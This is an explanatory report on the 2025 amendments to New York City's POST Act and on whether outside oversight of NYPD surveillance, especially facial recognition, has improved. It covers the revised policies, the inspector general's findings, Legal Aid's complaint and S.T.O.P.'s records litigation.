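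Naming products should help most with the vaguest policies, because outsiders can then compare a policy with what the product does. In *Testimony of Talia Kamran, Staff Attorney* (2025), Kamran, a lawyer at the public defense office Brooklyn Defender Services, said that the NYPD's policy on searching phones named neither of two products it uses, Cellebrite and GrayKey. According to Kamran, the NYPD wrote in the policy that it does not use such tools for "unauthorized access or hacking", although GrayKey can break into encrypted phones.

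The original Act let the NYPD describe the outside entities with access to its surveillance data by type, without naming them. The department must now name each entity and state what types of data that entity may receive and under what restrictions. It must also write a policy on when it shares data with other government agencies, including any steps it takes to keep the data out of civil immigration enforcement. The law does not expressly require it to publish that policy.

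As S.T.O.P. emphasized, the amendments require the NYPD to track the data it shares with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). But the department need not log data it gives to a task force that includes ICE if the data is for a criminal investigation and the department does not have sole control of it. At the February hearing, Siffert had called such task forces "a big loophole in our sanctuary rules", because data shared for a criminal case could later reach immigration officers. Siffert had suggested that the Council let the NYPD join a task force only if a written agreement prevented this. The Council instead required the department to name the agencies it knows are taking part. The public may therefore learn more about this sharing, but the data could still reach immigration officers.

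The Council did not change the Act's wording on how long the NYPD keeps data. Kamran had asked for a retention policy specific to each technology, since the NYPD was using the same stock text across its policies. Local Law 54 lets DOI, but not the public, see the retention terms in vendors' contracts. The NYPD could therefore comply with the amendments without explaining when a license plate scan becomes part of a case file.

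Kamran also wanted the NYPD to publish the itemized list of technologies instead of giving it to DOI on request, but the Council did not adopt this. Now that the policies must include product names, the public should be able to piece together much of the list from them, but only DOI can check it for omissions. DOI also gets the list less often than the inspector general had wanted. Intro 168 originally called for quarterly updates, but the Council settled on twice-yearly updates after Gerber objected in citymeetings.nyc's *NYPD's response to Intro 168 on surveillance technology reporting* (2025) that quarterly was too frequent.

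The yearly facial recognition audit under Local Law 55 is closer to a statistical report. The NYPD must count its searches, the possible matches and the crimes involved, but the law does not require it to check past searches for misuse or to do the testing for racial bias that Kamran had requested. The rules on edited images are stronger because an outside expert could use the saved copies to see how an investigator altered a face.

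### Closed loopholes and missing enforcement

On the day of the vote, S.T.O.P. (2025) welcomed the passage of Intros 480 and 168 as "closing loopholes" that the NYPD had used to conceal its surveillance. This is largely right for the policies themselves. The Council changed three features of the old wording that the NYPD had relied on: the law had not specified when a tool was new, had not required the names of outside agencies, and had referred to the disparate impact of the policy instead of the technology.

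Several of the new duties had no basis in the old law, so Albert Fox Cahn, S.T.O.P.'s executive director, overstated the case when he said that "if the NYPD followed the law, we wouldn't need these bills." *Testimony of DOI Commissioner Jocelyn E. Strauber on the POST Act* (Strauber, 2023) states that DOI had for the most part found no violations other than grouping. That summary understated the NYPD's failings, since the 2022 report had also faulted the department on outside access. Still, even if the NYPD had complied fully with the 2020 Act, New Yorkers would not have learned which agencies could see their data or whether drones fly more often over Black neighborhoods.

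Brooklyn Defender Services supported all three bills too, but Kamran argued that real oversight also needs "stronger enforcement mechanisms, such as court review". The Council did not add any. If the NYPD wrongly withholds a product name, DOI may report that in its audit, but its recommendations still do not bind the department. None of the three laws gives residents a right to sue.

If the NYPD disclosed so little before mainly because the Act was loosely worded, the amendments may be enough. Some evidence supports this explanation, since the department tends to comply with duties that are specific and have deadlines. It met the Act's deadline for its first policies in 2021, and it produced a separate policy covering Digidog once Local Law 56 set a deadline, after leaving its promise to the Council unfulfilled for a year.

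The evidence on data sharing supports Kamran's view. In 2022 the inspector general told the NYPD to begin disclosing what types of data outsiders could receive, as the 2020 Act already required. In 2024 the inspector general found the same information missing from the policy that covers StarChase. The Act's wording on this requirement was clear enough, but the department faced no consequence for ignoring it. A vague or false paragraph in a published policy is harder to spot than a missing document, and it can stand for years unless someone can order a correction.

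DOI is also a limited substitute for a court because it examines only a few technologies each year. Strauber told the Council that DOI could not feasibly audit all three dozen policies, which cover more than 80 technologies, every year. If residents had a right to sue, they could challenge the policies DOI does not audit. But they could win only better disclosure, because the amended Act still lets the NYPD use any technology it chooses once it has published a policy and waited 90 days.

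## Has outside oversight of NYPD surveillance improved since the amendments?

Outside oversight has improved, mainly because the inspector general now examines how officers use facial recognition as well as what the NYPD publishes about it. The policies the NYPD rewrote after the amendments are more specific on some points and vaguer on others. S.T.O.P. has also gone to court, which can force the department to release records but takes years.

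### The rewritten facial recognition policy

On February 4, 2026, the NYPD revised its facial recognition policy to comply with Local Law 56, the 2025 amendment on what the policies must contain. The table compares the first final version, *Facial Recognition* (2021), with the revised version, *Facial Recognition* (2026).

| Subject | April 2021 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Makers of the software | No names | Dataworks+ and Idemia |
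| Outside access | Local, state and federal agencies have "limited access" to NYPD computer systems under written agreements | No outside body has "direct access" to facial recognition data, but other police agencies can ask the NYPD to run a search |
| Searches beyond the NYPD's arrest and parole photos | One of two senior officials must approve | Three senior officials must approve |
| Editing of images before a search | No rule | Only brightness correction, cropping and rotation |
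| Retention of case records | Minimum periods for each type of case | A reference to an NYPD retention schedule, with no periods |
| Reporting a privacy breach to the city | "As soon as practicable" | Within 24 hours |
| Disparate impact | Accuracy varies between groups in some studies, but human review can correct errors | The NYPD "does not believe" the technology has shown any |

The rule on editing addresses one of the inspector general's main criticisms from 2022, when the department had no guidelines on it. Naming the software makers is also an improvement, since outside experts can look up how a company's products perform. But Local Law 56 requires product names too, and the NYPD gives none. The names matter because one company can sell several algorithms that differ in accuracy.

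The 2026 policy is clearer about outside access but probably still falls short of the law. The amended Act requires names, but the NYPD writes only that it may give information to "partnering law enforcement and city agencies". An agency that asks for a search result and gets it has received the data, even if nobody has "direct access", as the NYPD says. In 2022 the inspector general found that a federal drug-trafficking program held the details of every search. The NYPD does not mention that program in the new policy, so a reader can't tell whether the arrangement has ended.

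The policy's section on retention is less informative than it was five years ago. The department has replaced its list of minimum retention periods with a statement that it follows a schedule approved by two other city agencies. The NYPD may be free to do this, since the Council did not change the retention requirement in 2025.

The section on disparate impact now covers the technology itself, as the amended Act requires. The NYPD has also dropped its claim about a federal study, which the inspector general found did not support the claim. The department now writes that federal testers have found "major improvements" in accuracy and that several people review each possible match. It concludes that any "theoretical risks" do not result in disparate impacts. These arguments address only software errors. Even a perfectly accurate system could affect one group more heavily if the police searched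 for members of that group more often, and the NYPD gives no figures on whom it searches for.

Most of the safeguards section is the same as in 2021, including the description of how the department stores passwords. The NYPD did correct its claim to reduce the risk of "impartial" policing, which now reads "partial". It did not correct a sentence saying that some software is less accurate for "groups other than non-white males", where the writer must have meant white males. The policy's table of changes still describes the 2021 edits. For 2026 the NYPD says only that it revised the policy to comply with the new law, so readers have to compare the versions line by line to find out what changed.

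### Does the NYPD still group technologies?

The NYPD does group several products under one policy, though the clearest example is fairly harmless. The NYPD's *Audiovisual Recording Devices, Overt* (2026) covers Sony, Liberty and GoPro cameras that officers use openly, for instance to film a suspected drunk driver being offered a breath test. The amended Act allows a single policy for products that do the same job, as these cameras plainly do.

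The same policy also covers hardware that a technical unit can add to a camera to stream live video to another location. Treating this as the same function is harder to justify, because streamed video goes to an NYPD server, where new recordings overwrite the oldest ones, while an ordinary camera stores its recordings locally and stops when its memory is full. The NYPD helpfully explains this difference but does not name the streaming hardware's maker, though it could argue that the hardware is merely an accessory.

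Other policies that group technologies together may matter more. The NYPD still has one policy for all its "data analysis tools", the category S.T.O.P. had the most reason to call uninformative in 2021. That policy, *Data Analysis Tools* (2026), has the same date as the camera policy and a similar table describing old edits. The NYPD's *Electronic Record Management Systems* (2026) also covers several systems.

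Much of the camera policy is stock text. Its passages on computer security, vendors, internal audits and racial profiling match the facial recognition policy almost word for word, and the NYPD's *Iris Recognition* (2026) has the same paragraph on discrimination. Some of this repetition is reasonable, because the same computer systems hold the data. But the camera policy refers to "audio-only" devices in three places, apparently because someone copied the text from a policy on sound recorders. One of these is the promise to publish an addendum if the NYPD finds a new use for the technology, so the promise, read literally, doesn't apply to cameras.

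The NYPD now discloses more in the policy about how it combines its tools. It confirms in a footnote that it may run stills from these cameras through facial recognition, as S.T.O.P. had pointed out in 2021.

### The Legal Aid complaint and the arrest of Trevis Williams

In August 2025, while the old facial recognition policy was still in force, the Legal Aid Society asked the inspector general to investigate whether police were following it. In its complaint, the Legal Aid Society (2025) said that the Facial Identification Section, which runs searches for detectives, had searched the NYPD's photographs and found no possible matches, but that the Intelligence Division's Special Activities Unit had then found some.

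Legal Aid suspected that the intelligence unit was searching other collections of photographs, which the policy allows only with approval from senior officials. The suspicion is reasonable, but different software or a better image could also produce a new match from the same photographs. Legal Aid also alleged that the unit had failed to document its searches properly. The NYPD does not mention in either version of the policy that the Intelligence Division has its own facial recognition unit.

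The complaint also alleged that the NYPD had used the fire department as a proxy. The Legal Aid Society's summary (2025) described a misdemeanor case arising from a protest, in which the fire department identified a suspect with driver's license photographs and Clearview AI, a company whose software searches images collected from the internet. The 2026 policy explains how the NYPD handles search requests from other agencies, but its only provision on the NYPD's own requests to other agencies is the approval rule.

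One of Legal Aid's examples was its client Trevis Williams, whom police arrested in April 2025 over a public lewdness incident in Manhattan. By his account in The Chief's *NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report*, the suspect was 5 feet 6 inches tall, and he is 6 feet 2. He spent two days in custody. His lawyer, Diane Akerman, said prosecutors continued the case even after the defense told them it had evidence that he was nowhere near the scene. The case was dismissed. Legal Aid counts seven wrongful arrests involving facial recognition over five years. The citywide total is probably higher, because that count covers only cases Legal Aid has seen.

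An NYPD spokesperson told reporters that officers "cannot and will never make an arrest solely using" facial recognition, according to Amsterdam News' *Probe NYPD misuse of facial recognition, Legal Aid urges inspector general* (2025). Williams's case is consistent with this, because a woman had also picked his photograph from a set police showed her. Her choice was weak corroboration, though, since facial recognition software selects people who look like the suspect, and a witness may well pick such a person even if he is innocent. His height was independent evidence, and it suggested that he was not the suspect.

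### The inspector general's November 2026 report

Before this report, the clearest sign of progress was in the New York City Department of Investigation's April 2026 annual review, which recorded that the NYPD had implemented six of the 15 recommendations from 2022. The Council's 2025 legislation may have contributed more to that progress than the inspector general's persuasion.

The inspector general published a report on facial recognition on November 17, 2026, that included Legal Aid's letter. The Chief reports that the inspector general again found the NYPD largely compliant with the POST Act but identified gaps in training, oversight and record keeping. DOI's new commissioner, Nadia Shihata, said there was "room for the NYPD to strengthen transparency and control" of the technology. The NYPD, which has until mid-February 2027 to respond, said it was reviewing the report.

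The most serious finding is that supervisors did not review many of the searches. The figures come from two news summaries by CaraComp, a company that sells facial recognition software. *Facial Recognition Systems* (2026) states that the Intelligence Division ran about 26,000 searches in 2025, about a third of them without a supervisor's review. *Biometrics* (2026) attributes the 26,000 searches to the Facial Identification Section, but states that the Intelligence Division ran about 8,700 without review. Since 8,700 is about a third of 26,000, the two accounts are consistent only if the Intelligence Division ran all 26,000, so the figures are best treated as provisional.

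Even if the figures are right, they may overstate how often officers broke the rules. Under the published policy, a supervisor must approve a possible match before it goes to the detective, so a search that finds nobody needs no such approval. But the policy also tells staff to discuss each use of the technology with a supervisor, and the approval rule is meant to prevent unreviewed matches.

The missing reviews also weaken the NYPD's argument that its software has no disparate impact, which relies partly on review by several people. If supervisors skipped many of those reviews, the department can't assume they caught the software's errors.

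CaraComp also reports that the inspector general made 17 recommendations, and that investigators broke department policy by using public photographs of well-known people as stand-ins in searches. Clare Garvie, a researcher at Georgetown Law, had found a similar practice years earlier. According to Fox 5 NY's *NYPD defends how it uses facial-recognition tech*, police had searched with a picture of the actor Woody Harrelson in place of a grainy image of a suspect.

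One unit also made nearly 100 approved requests for Customs and Border Protection to search photographs outside the NYPD's collection, according to CaraComp. The NYPD's rules would permit such searches with approval. But the requests presumably involved sending images to a federal agency that enforces immigration law, and the NYPD does not name that agency in the policy it published a few weeks after the year ended.

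These findings are consistent with the conclusion that the NYPD largely complies with the Act, because officers who ignore a published rule violate the policy rather than the Act. Legal Aid said the report confirmed its concern that the NYPD "disregards constitutional protections". The report supports Legal Aid's complaint about poor controls, but a finding about the POST Act does not show whether the NYPD violated the Constitution.

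The report is still a clear improvement on 2022, when the inspector general found most of the policies too vague to use for auditing officers. The requirement for a supervisor's approval is specific enough to check, and the inspector general has now apparently done so. However, that rule dates from 2021, so the improvement can't be credited to the 2025 amendments.

### What S.T.O.P. has won in court

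New York's Freedom of Information Law lets anyone request government records and go to court if an agency refuses. S.T.O.P. and Amnesty International used it to obtain more than 2,700 NYPD documents after a five-year lawsuit. JURIST's *Rights groups claim 2,700 NYPD documents disclosed in lawsuit reveal ‘surveillance abuses’* reports that a state court ordered their disclosure in 2022. The groups released them in November 2025.

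In Amnesty International's *USA* (2025), the groups say the documents reveal unlawful surveillance of protesters and communities of color. JURIST reports that the documents show repeated use of facial recognition on people engaged in everyday activities and political expression. The NYPD says in its policy that it does not use facial recognition to monitor and identify people in crowds or at political rallies. The groups' account is hard to reconcile with this policy, although many of the records probably predate it.

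Legal Aid had a similar success in February 2025, when an appeals court ordered the NYPD to release its facial recognition contracts, according to Biometric Update's *Appeals court orders NYPD facial recognition contracts made public*. Jerome Greco, who heads Legal Aid's digital forensics unit, expected to learn what the department spends, how it is supposed to use the products, and what privacy measures the contracts contain. The 2025 amendments, by contrast, let only DOI see the data terms in such contracts.

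S.T.O.P.'s current dispute is much larger. According to *The Fight to Release 125,000 NYPD Surveillance Records* (Pinto, 2026), it filed 13 requests in 2023 and 2024. They cover the surveillance of protesters, mobile wiretaps, the NYPD's dealings with Clearview AI and the data analysis company Palantir, and the Domain Awareness System, a network that links the department's cameras, sensors and databases. By late October 2026, after years of delays, denials and appeals, the NYPD risked being held in contempt of court over some 125,000 records. A judge can hold someone in contempt for disobeying a court order and punish them with fines or jail. Police Commissioner Jessica Tisch could be held personally responsible.

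A judge can order the NYPD to hand over a document and penalize it if it doesn't, but the inspector general can only report a refusal. A court can also give critics direct access to records, while much of what the NYPD must give DOI under the amendments stays confidential.

But records lawsuits have limits. The law lets agencies withhold some police records and doesn't require them to create new ones. A judge in such a case cannot order supervisors to review searches or tell the NYPD to stop using a product. The process is also slow. Garvie spent more than two years in litigation to obtain 3,700 pages on how the NYPD edits photographs. She told Fox 5 NY that the department first said all the records were exempt and then said it had none.

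The amendments may make future lawsuits more productive, because the NYPD must now log some of its data sharing and every edit to a facial recognition image. The department could still argue that the new records are exempt from disclosure.

### The case for a ban

S.T.O.P. doesn't think disclosure is enough. It told the Council in 2025 that the city should ban police use of facial recognition, and it repeated the call with Amnesty International when they released the 2,700 documents. Neither the inspector general nor a court hearing a records case can impose a ban, so S.T.O.P. would have to persuade legislators.

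The NYPD responds that facial recognition solves serious crimes. When calls for a ban grew in 2020, a deputy commissioner said that "to not use technology like this would be negligent", according to Biometric Update's *NYPD's new facial recognition policy sparks immediate calls for a ban*. The department told Fox 5 NY that leads from the technology had helped it identify murderers, rapists and missing people. The department also uses facial recognition to identify the dead and people with memory loss. The inspector general accepts part of this argument. In the 2022 report, the New York City Department of Investigation wrote that such tools "can play an important role in protecting public safety".

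A total ban would give up those benefits, so the case for it depends partly on whether rules can prevent the harm. Rules might have protected Williams, since a detective who compared his height with the suspect's would have had good reason to doubt the match. But the NYPD already required corroborating evidence before an arrest, and police arrested him anyway. If supervisors did skip thousands of required reviews in 2025, that would strengthen S.T.O.P.'s argument that written safeguards are unreliable.

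The public safety argument is also much stronger for a murder than for a minor offense. In 2021 the NYPD wrote that it used facial recognition for robberies, burglaries, assaults, shootings and "other serious crimes". In the 2026 version it dropped "serious". Williams's case concerned public lewdness, and the fire department's search concerned a misdemeanor at a protest. Limiting the technology to serious crimes, missing people and the unidentified dead would preserve most of the benefits the NYPD cites, but would not satisfy S.T.O.P.
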